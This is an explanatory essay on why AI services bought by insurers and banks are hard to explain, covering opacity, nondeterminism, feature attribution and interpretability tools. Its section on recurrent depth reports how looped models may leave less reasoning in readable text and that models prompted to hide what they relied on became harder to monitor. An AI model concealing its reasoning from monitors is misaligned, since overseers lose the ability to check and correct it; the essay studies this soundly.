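# The black-box problem in contracted AI services: what vendors can and cannot explain, and what customers can rely on

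## The parties to an AI service contract and the kinds of opacity

The black-box problem in contracted AI services is the difficulty of finding out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output when the organisation acting on that output gets it through a service it bought. Customers include banks, hospitals, insurers and public offices, which buy services that sort, score and draft. The vendor, which sells the service, often did not train the model inside it. The developer, which did train the model, usually cannot trace a given output to reasons a person would recognise. The customer still has to answer for what it does with the output, and its contract may run for years.

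In a hypothetical case, an insurer signs a five-year contract for a service that reads each incoming household claim and recommends paying it, refusing it or passing it to a human handler. The vendor rents its model from a developer through a cloud host. In the second year, the service recommends refusing a claim for water damage under a kitchen floor. The reason given in an attached note is that the leak was gradual and the policy excludes gradual damage. The insurer refuses the claim. Four months later the claimant complains, and the insurer asks the vendor why the service recommended refusal.

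### Who stands between the model and the insurer

The insurer contracts with one supplier, but that supplier is part of an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network of organisations linked by relationships that matter to developing or deploying AI. The study started from 36 large model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and cloud companies to application builders and business users. Many of them have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, rents them out and runs its own chatbot, so if an insurer bought triage from such a company, its vendor would also be the developer. Public documents leave out private deals, so an insurer that wanted to know its own chain would have to ask the vendor.

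Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, follow a model from the developer, through one or more firms that adapt it to a use, to the professional user and finally to the recipient, who experiences the result but has no part in producing it. Here the vendor is an adapting firm, the insurer is the professional user and the claimant is the recipient. The developer knows the model's limitations and its known ways of failing, but not how others will use it. Adapting firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they shape the model for the setting in which it can do harm. The insurer understands its own use of the service best but may never hear of a weakness that the developer found before release. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture of the system.

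The developer holds the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes. It also has the training records and the results of its own tests. But it may well have no record of the claim. For example, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out other firms' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS staff operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the prompts (the text that goes into the model) or the answers.

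The host may keep a temporary record of prompts and answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days when a model's developer requires human review, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also gives a 30-day limit for most OpenAI models, but only for traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. AWS stores these copies to detect abuse and does not share them with the developers.

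When a vendor buys directly from the developer, the developer holds the record instead, again only for a short time. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, though approved customers can opt out. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limit for API traffic, with exceptions that include legal duties and breaches of its usage policy. The insurer asks its question after four months, when the only surviving record of what the model received and returned will ordinarily be one that the vendor or the insurer chose to keep.

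The vendor holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before every claim, such as which exclusions to check and when to recommend refusal. It may also have trained the rented model further on insurance cases. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the same arrangement with a maker of healthcare apps that adapts another organisation's language model, and finds that it makes it less clear who is responsible for quality and who is liable. The vendor may not know every instruction the model receives. Each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, and the others will often be unaware of it.

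The vendor usually lacks the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that no display setting returns the original. The vendor can get either a summary written by a different model or nothing, which is the default on the newer models. Each block of reasoning also comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which the vendor passes back unchanged when a conversation continues. A vendor that logs its traffic may therefore have the complete reasoning text for the refused claim but be unable to read it. On several models, a prompt that tries to get the reasoning included in the answer may be refused. OpenAI also shows reasoning only in summarised form, "for safety" according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic gives the prevention of misuse as its reason.

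The insurer has the claim form, the photographs, the plumber's invoice, the policy wording and the outcomes of earlier claims. It is the party best placed to judge whether the refusal was right, but it has the least information about how the model reached that decision.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

A system is opaque to a person who cannot trace its outputs to understandable reasons. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. He takes up a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to someone at a certain time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly everything one would need to know to judge the result. The triage service can thus be more opaque to the insurer than to the vendor, or become less opaque between the second and fourth years of the contract.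 Read strictly, the definition sets a standard that no human claims handler would meet either. Müller accepts that people hardly ever know all the relevant facts. He writes that we ask for justification "to an extent", and for more of it when the stakes are high.

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, and the refused claim involves all of them. The simplest is secrecy, where a company withholds something it knows about its system, as the vendor might with its system prompt. The second is lack of technical skill. The insurer's claims manager could receive every log and every line of code and still be unable to read them. The third is the scale and form of learned models, which compute their outputs using a very large set of numbers that do not correspond to the steps of a human argument, so even someone with full access and training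 would be unable to interpret them.

Only secrecy yields to disclosure, and then only to disclosure by whoever has the secret.

| What the insurer cannot see | Source of the opacity | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's system prompt and its rule for recommending refusal | Secrecy | The vendor discloses them |
| The exact text that the model received for this claim | Secrecy | The vendor discloses it, if it kept a log |
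| The original reasoning text | Secrecy | The developer releases it; the vendor cannot |
| What a log or a test report means | Lack of technical skill | The insurer hires or trains someone, or the vendor writes in plain terms |
| How the parameters turned this claim into a recommendation to refuse | Scale and form | No disclosure would; it takes research into the model |

Most vendors that rent a model could not hand over its parameters, because the developer keeps them secret. But some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. An insurer that ran triage on such a model would have all the parameters and still not have a reason for the refusal.

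Disclosure also depends on someone upstream knowing about the risk. According to Reed and colleagues, a risk can stay hidden from the customer because suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. It can also stay hidden because the supplier that created it never noticed it, or because it comes from the way the parts interact and appears only in use. A contract can compel a vendor to pass on what it knows, but not a weakness that nobody has found. The vendor may also struggle to press the developer for more information. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another, and a vendor that cannot easily switch has little bargaining power.

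Müller instead classifies opacity by who lacks an explanation and whether anyone could find one. Under shallow opacity, the affected person does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution using it could find out if it wanted to. His example is a bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided". Under standard, or black-box, opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, no expert could find the answer even with the best efforts. Müller's cases of deep opacity all concern what a body of data might reveal. For example, whether an anonymous dataset will stay anonymous depends on methods that nobody has invented yet and on other data that someone may one day combine with it. In the insurer's contract, deep opacity would rule out a reliable promise that no one could ever identify claimants from the stored files, but it has little to do with why the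 service recommended refusing this claim. The reasons for that recommendation are subject to standard opacity, and also to shallow opacity wherever the vendor or the developer withholds information.

Müller is not quite consistent about whether research can lift standard opacity. In one passage he writes that it concerns what experts can know "even after research", and in another he contrasts deep opacity with a kind that "the expert analyst can overcome". Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more pessimistic. They separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a person competent to understand it cannot, either because it has too many connections to go through or because a retrained version replaces it before anyone has finished the review. Such a replacement is a real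 possibility over a five-year contract. A system is opaque in principle when no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways.

Wood and Rebera argue that such systems are opaque in principle because they settle part of their own program during training, not necessarily with a person overseeing the process. This is a good reason to think that nobody understood the result when training ended, but a weaker reason to think that nobody ever could. Wood and Rebera themselves include mathematics that is not yet known among the causes of opacity in principle. The difference matters in practice to the insurer, because if the opacity is only a matter of present knowledge, the vendor may later be able to explain what it cannot explain now. A long contract should allow for that change.

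### Explanation, reliance and trust

Explaining the refusal means showing why the service recommended refusing this claim rather than paying it. As Müller puts it, a person who asks "why?" about such a decision is looking for a justification in terms of reasons as well as for a cause. The insurer therefore needs to know what in the file led the model to its recommendation, and whether that is a proper ground for refusal under the policy.

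A faithful explanation matches what produced the output. The note about a gradual leak is faithful if signs of a gradual leak in the file led the model towards refusal. If the claimant's postcode led it there instead, the note is unfaithful, even if the leak was gradual and the refusal was correct.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to people, whether or not it is faithful. Any claims handler would recognise gradual damage as a ground, and the note would sound just as plausible if the postcode had determined the decision. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, and that this explanation may have no connection with the truth.

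A customer relies on a vendor when it plans on the service working, and trusts the vendor when it is also open to betrayal. Annette Baier drew this distinction in 1986. According to the entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them without trusting them. For example, an insurer that decides every twentieth claim again by hand and charges the vendor for the errors is relying on the service. It would be trusting the vendor if it took the vendor's word that any faults would be reported.

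Answering the insurer's question requires answering three others. The first is what anyone can know about how the model came to recommend refusing this claim. The second is how much of that the vendor can truthfully include in its reply. The third is what else the insurer can rely on for the rest of the five years if that reply is short.

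## Why a trained model does not contain a readable reason

An older claims system might refuse a claim for a leak because a programmer wrote a rule that treats damage developing over more than fourteen days as gradual. Anyone who questioned the refusal could read the rule and dispute it. The model in the insurer's triage service contains no such rule, because nobody wrote one.

### From training to one output

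A language model starts as a fixed sequence of arithmetical steps with random parameters. The developer feeds it text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training software compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which is 1.61 if that probability was 20% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Calculus shows, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and the software moves each one a little in that direction:

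new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds adjust the parameters in much the same way but use other measures, such as how people rate the answers. A vendor that trains a rented model further on old insurance claims does the same on a smaller scale.

The developer chooses the data, the measure of error and the layout of the model, but the training process sets the parameter values. Whatever lets the model tell a gradual leak from a burst pipe arose because it lowered the error on some examples, and it may depend on parameters that also help the model write French or fix code. The training records are little help because each example changed a great many parameters very slightly, and later examples changed them again.

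When the triage service receives a claim, the model converts the file's tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a few simple functions. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. This process produces both the recommendation to refuse the claim and the note about a gradual leak.

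Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 500 tokens therefore performs about

2 × 100,000,000,000 × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations.

A person checking one operation per second would need about three million years. This excludes reading the claim file, which takes similar arithmetic for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and do proportionally less arithmetic, so checking it might take a few hundred thousand years.

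### Why a complete trace is not a reason

A developer that kept the claim file and the random draws could make an exact and complete record of these operations. It might show, for example, that the 4,817th number in the thirtieth layer was 0.62. But the insurer wants to know whether the model recommended refusal because of the plumber's invoice or because of the postcode, and the record has no entry for either, only the numbers the model converted them into.

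A trace also does not show which operations mattered to the decision. Most of the 10¹⁴ operations would have come out much the same for a claim that the service recommended paying. To find the ones that made the difference, someone would have to change the file, run the model again and compare, and each new run produces another trace as long as the first. A reason also has to apply to other cases, and a list of multiplications applies to only one file. If the insurer knows that a claim was refused because the leak was gradual, it knows what to expect for the next gradual leak.

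A record of every transistor that switches during a spreadsheet calculation would be unreadable, but an accountant can open the spreadsheet and read the formula. A trained model has no written formula above its arithmetic. There may be one to discover, and mechanistic interpretability research looks for it by trying to work out the model's internal computation. Developers do not yet have one either. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), leading AI companies admit that they do not fully understand what they have built.

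### Many concepts in the same units

Studying what makes each of a language model's internal units, or neurons, respond mostly fails to reveal meaning in the trace, though it is the obvious approach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that reacts to the name of a city in one text, the way a date is written in another and a piece of computer code in a third.

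The leading account of this mixing is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across several units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. One network was trained to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present together, it gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

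A pentagon of insurance concepts shows what this does to anyone reading the units. Suppose that two units hold five possible causes of damage:

| Cause present in the claim | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual leak | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Burst pipe | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Storm | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Theft | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Fire | 0.31 | −0.95 |

An analyst who sees only a reading of 0.31 on unit 1 cannot tell a burst pipe from a fire. Unit 2 reads zero for a gradual leak, but it would also read zero if the claim mentioned none of the five causes. The two units together identify the cause. For each cause, the next layer can multiply each unit's reading by the matching number in that cause's row and add the two results. For a burst pipe, this gives 1.00 on the burst-pipe row, 0.31 on the rows for gradual leak and storm, and −0.81 on the other two. If the layer ignores everything below 0.4, only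 the burst pipe is left.

The scheme breaks down when two causes occur together. When a fire bursts a pipe, the two rows add together and the units read 0.62 and 0.00, exactly what a gradual leak of strength 0.62 would produce. On the same test, the gradual leak scores 0.62 and passes, while the fire and the burst pipe score 0.19 each and fail. The network therefore registers the one cause that the policy excludes and misses both real causes. Such errors can persist through training if the combination is rare enough.

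Collisions are much weaker in real models, which have thousands of dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition therefore lets a network represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, but an analyst has to find their directions without a table like the one above. Changing one unit to see what happens doesn't help much, because it disturbs every concept that shares the unit. Rare concepts are the natural candidates for sharing, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, so an unusual policy exclusion may be harder to locate than a common one.

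It is less certain how much of this applies to commercial models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) cautions that neurons with several meanings do not by themselves prove superposition. Some tools can partly separate the mixed concepts, and the review notes that these tools can find interpretable concepts even where there is no superposition. Whatever its cause, the mixing means the insurer could not learn why the claim failed by having someone read the units one by one.

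### The same claim, a different answer

If the insurer sends the same claim through the service again, it may get a different recommendation, partly because the software deliberately draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If "refuse" has a probability of 60% at the decisive point and "refer" has 40%, the service will refuse the claim about six times in ten. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes the draws repeatable. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing at random.

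A model's output can vary even when the same request is repeated at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

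The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the insurer's result, although no information passes between the customers.

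Differences this small matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such case. On one hardware setting, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead and the two outputs diverged. The study ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these settings. Models that write long reasoning text are more vulnerable to these differences because one changed word early on can change everything after it.

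Developers could remove this variation, but the service would be slower. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. Yuan and colleagues nearly eliminated the variation by calculating with more digits. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem. Vendors that don't offer it are therefore partly making a choice about speed and cost. The variation may also be modest for short outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that the results of thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's commercial service diverged at only a small number of token positions.

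Explaining the refusal now means explaining both why the model was likely to recommend refusal for this file and why it did so that day. If 100 repeat runs all recommend refusal, the second question hardly matters. If 55 recommend refusal and 45 recommend a human handler, then part of the answer is chance, or how busy the server was, and neither is a ground for refusing a claim. A single rerun four months later cannot distinguish these situations, and an explanation of the rerun may not explain the original refusal. Perfect repeatability would remove the second question but not the first, since a model that always refuses the claim can be just as opaque.

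### Recurrent depth

Reasoning text at least puts some of a model's intermediate steps into words, though those words may not fully match the computation. A design called recurrent depth, or looping, lets a model do more of its work between one written token and the next. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model repeats the same layers several times before it writes the next token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives the effective depth as the number of layers times the number of loops when the whole stack repeats. ByteDance's open model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and runs them four times by default, for an effective depth of 192 with no added parameters.

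More loops can replace written steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses a construction in which one written token stands for a run of consecutive steps, and the steps in between remain in the model's internal numbers. The paper adds that ordinary training may not easily teach a model to work this way, because predicting the next token gives no direct guidance on the hidden steps.

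Open models such as Ouro are publicly known to use looping. The dispute in 2026 concerned a commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth for part of the model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its extent to keep the reasoning legible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the report. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* noted that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth.

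*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes one checkable statement from Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That allows some looping but rules out a very large amount. The number of loops is not public, and the post's figure of three or four is its author's guess. The post also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, who objected that the statement would still be true of a model whose depth was set low for now but could easily be increased. An outside test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found that, without written reasoning, Astra could carry step-by-step calculations about four times as far as the next best OpenAI model. Its author grants that this proves nothing by itself. In October, Wang and colleagues still described Astra's looping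 as speculation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, states that Astra's monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect what the model is doing from its reasoning text, fell relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The statement does not mention looping (recurrent depth), and an OpenAI researcher attributed the fall to greater capability. A week after the release, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) referred to "architecture rumors". In a separate post, Raschka argued that a looped model may need fewer written steps, but that a larger ordinary model would show the same effect. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found in experiments on small open models that looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than comparable ordinary ones, though adding loops did reduce monitorability on some tasks when the prompt told the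 model to hide what it had relied on.

Either route leaves less of the computation in words, so the insurer does not need to settle the dispute about architecture. Over a five-year contract, the vendor may move to a newer model more than once.

### Whether the opacity is avoidable

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that much of this trouble is unnecessary. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, which means tables with meaningful columns such as age, claim amount or number of earlier claims. She says that simple models a person can read often do about as well on such data as complex ones, once the columns are properly prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.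 It may use more than 130 items of information, but a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin also rejected the usual remedy of keeping the opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original in every case, the original would be redundant. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader does not know which. She added that a company can charge for a secret model more easily than for a rule list that fits on a card, so the market may supply opaque models for tasks that do not require them. This incentive also applies to the triage vendor.

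The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate, and that accuracy matters to the people affected. If a readable model made the right decision on 93% of claims and an opaque one on 94%, choosing the readable one would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000. Recent evidence for such a gap is mixed. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. The readable models add up a separate curve for each column, so a person can see what each column contributed. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Noah Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presented a large pre-trained network that outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. That result weakens Rudin's claim for small datasets,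 but an insurer with hundreds of thousands of past claims would still have to test both kinds of model on its own records. A small loss of measured accuracy may also be worth accepting if handlers can see a wrong rule and correct it.

Free text is a more serious difficulty for Rudin's proposal. The household claim arrives as a description in the claimant's words, a plumber's invoice and some photographs, and a rule list cannot process any of them. No readable model comes close to a large language model at that work. Some researchers are trying to build language models that are easier to analyse from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this approach, interpretability by design, as an alternative to analysing a conventional model afterwards. The approach aims to make a model's internal concepts easier for analysts to access, but it does not produce a rule that a claims handler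 could apply.

The insurer's task, however, combines reading with deciding, and the two do not need the same model. A language model could extract a few facts from the file, such as the source of the water and how long it had been escaping, and a written rule could then apply the exclusion. The ground for refusal would then be a rule that anyone could read. The extraction would still be opaque, but a handler could check a statement such as "the leak lasted several weeks" against the plumber's invoice without knowing how the model arrived at it. This approach would work badly for claims that depend on facts other than those chosen for extraction.

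## What analysis can recover about a single output

The triage service uses one large model both to read the claim and to decide on it, so anyone who wants the reason for the refusal has to recover it afterwards. An analyst can change the claim file and see whether the output changes, which requires only permission to send claims to the model. An analyst who has the model's parameters can also study the intermediate numbers it computes before producing the output.

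### Dividing a refusal between two inputs

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output. Many tools, including the widely used SHAP, build on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. For part *i* of an input with *n* parts, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

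Here S is a group of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only that group. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when *i* joins the group, and the left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score from adding *i* when the parts are added in a random order.

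Suppose that only two parts of the water-damage file are in question, the plumber's invoice (A) and the claimant's postcode (B), and that the score is the probability that the service recommends refusal.

| What the model receives | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Invoice only | 0.3 |
| Postcode only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The two parts can be added in two orders. The invoice adds 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.6 if it comes after the postcode (from 0.2 to 0.8), so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.4. The postcode adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.1 with neither part to 0.8 with both.

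An analyst could instead remove one part at a time from the full file. Removing the invoice lowers the score by 0.6, and removing the postcode lowers it by 0.5. These drops add up to 1.1, more than the whole rise, because 0.4 of the rise appears only when both parts are present and is therefore counted in both drops. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.4 equally between the two parts.

Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers to "how much did the invoice matter?". Shapley values suit questions about each input's share of the score. Removing an input shows what would have happened without it, which is usually what a complaint is about. If the service recommends refusal at any score above 0.5, it would not have recommended refusing this claim without the postcode, and an insurer that saw only "postcode: 0.3" would not learn this.

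Real files have more than two parts, and each extra part doubles the number of versions to test. Twenty parts make 1,048,576 versions, so software usually tests only a sample. If the service returns a recommendation without a probability, the analyst must also run each version repeatedly and count the refusals. With 100 runs of each of the four versions above, the estimate of 0.4 for the invoice would have a margin of error of about 0.08.

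### Why attribution methods disagree

Data scientists often find that two attribution methods explain the same output differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they interviewed practitioners and measured how often common methods conflict. Of those interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work. The study left open how to tell which explanation is reliable.

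Explanation methods can differ widely on the same output. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, based on 12 inputs. A version of SHAP gave the first input a strong influence, while DiCE ranked the ninth as most important. DiCE uses counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the input data that show whether the output changes too. These produce explanations such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". A single output can have many such explanations, and the researchers found more than 100 for each applicant in a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs.

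Explanations can also differ between models that make nearly the same predictions. Bordt and colleagues trained two quite different models on the same diabetes data, and the models agreed on 94% of their predictions. For one patient, both models made the same prediction, but SHAP gave a different explanation for each. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree when applied to them. Customers would then avoid contradictory reports, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

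Some of the limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between this output and a baseline, and linear means that adding two models together adds their scores. The paper proves that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the model close to the input. A test that uses only the score therefore does no better than random guessing at whether a small change in the feature would raise or lower the output.

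An attribution score does not show whether a small change in an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model scores claims for refusal using only the length of a leak. It gives a 20-day leak 0.8, and its average score over a set of comparison claims is 0.4. Any complete attribution method, meaning one whose scores add up to the difference between the output and that average, must then give the length of the leak a score of 0.4. The refusal score might still be rising at day 20, or it might have peaked at day 15 and be falling. A claimant who reads "length of leak: +0.4" will assume that a slightly shorter leak would have helped, but if the score is falling at day 20, a shorter leak would have hurt. Running the model at 19 and 21 days would settle the question.

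*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result: when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the invoice and the claimant's own account both describe a slow drip. Training could produce one model that relies mainly on the invoice and another, just as accurate, that relies mainly on the account. If the ranking is faithful to each model, it changes when one model replaces the other, so it is not stable. If the ranking stays the same, it is either wrong about one of the models or incomplete because it leaves the two inputs unranked. So after a model update in the third year, the insurer could find that the main ground for a type of refusal has changed while the recommendations have stayed much the same.

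### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues are most concerned about who chooses the method. A vendor debugging its own service wants the explanation that best exposes the fault. Once the insurer has complained, it may prefer one that nobody can contest. In the example above, the postcode's influence is 0.5 by removal, 0.3 by Shapley value and 0.1 if the analyst adds it to an otherwise empty file. A vendor that wanted to play down the postcode could truthfully report that the postcode alone raised the refusal score by only 0.1.

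The vendor also decides what "without the postcode" means. SHAP typically replaces the postcode with values from a reference set of other cases. In a small artificial example, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the influence from one feature to another by changing only the reference set. If the triage vendor compared the refused claim only with claims from the same postcode, the postcode would score zero, because it would always be replaced with itself.

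They advise an outside examiner who can send the model test cases to ignore the supplied explanations and test the decisions directly. They also conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. This is right about how credit is divided but too sweeping about the model. The four refusal scores in the table are facts, at least once everyone agrees on what replaces a missing part, and a vendor that reported all four would have little left to select. With 20 parts there are about a million scores, too many for anyone to read, so the vendor could again choose which ones to report. The experiments used tables with fixed columns. For a claim file in ordinary prose, the vendor would also choose where one part of the text ends and the next begins.

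### Separating the concepts inside a model

Even an accurate score for the invoice would not show what the model concluded from it. The model may have inferred a slow leak or taken the untidy handwriting as a sign of fraud. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the answer in the activations, the numbers the model computes between its input and its output.

Because one unit can respond to several concepts, analysts often begin with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that re-expresses the activations as a short list of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. Building one takes five steps:

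1. The analyst runs a large body of text through the model and records the activations at one layer.
2. An encoder converts each set of activations into a list several times as long, in which nearly every entry is zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce the squared rebuilding error plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths, where λ sets how heavily active features count against the result.
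5. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

The penalty in step 4 distinguishes between accounts that fit the activations equally well. In the pentagon of insurance concepts, a burst pipe gave readings of 0.31 and 0.95 on the two units. A gradual leak and a storm, each with a strength of 1.62, would give the same readings. The strengths add up to 1.00 for the burst pipe alone and 3.24 for the pair, so the burst pipe has the lower penalty. When a fire bursts a pipe, the network mistakenly registers a gradual leak, which has a lower penalty than the fire and burst pipe together. The analysis therefore recovers the network's mistake, which an explanation of the refusal needs to show.

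Sparse autoencoders are less dependable on real models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half of the features reappear when an analyst trains a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary, so a feature for an unusual policy exclusion might be found in one run and missed in the next. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. In the review's example, a feature for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Similarly, a feature for gradual damage might not activate on a claim about mould.

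When the analyst already knows which concept to look for, a probe is often more accurate. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property in the activations. It shows only that the information is present. The postcode is in the triage model's input, so a probe could probably detect it whether or not it affected the recommendation. To show that it did, the analyst would have to alter that information inside the model and see whether the recommendation changed.

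### Tracing one answer

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the output. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, published by Anthropic in March 2025, introduced attribution graphs to trace this. The analyst first trains a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process the activations at each position in the text. The replacement resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts each block's output instead of reconstructing its input. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one.

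The analyst then adapts the replacement to a single prompt. They keep two things fixed from the original run: attention, which carries information between positions in the text, and the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in range. They also add a correction at each layer for whatever the replacement gets wrong. The replacement then matches the original's activations on that prompt. The remaining links between features are simple enough for software to calculate how much each active feature contributed directly to each later one and to the next token.

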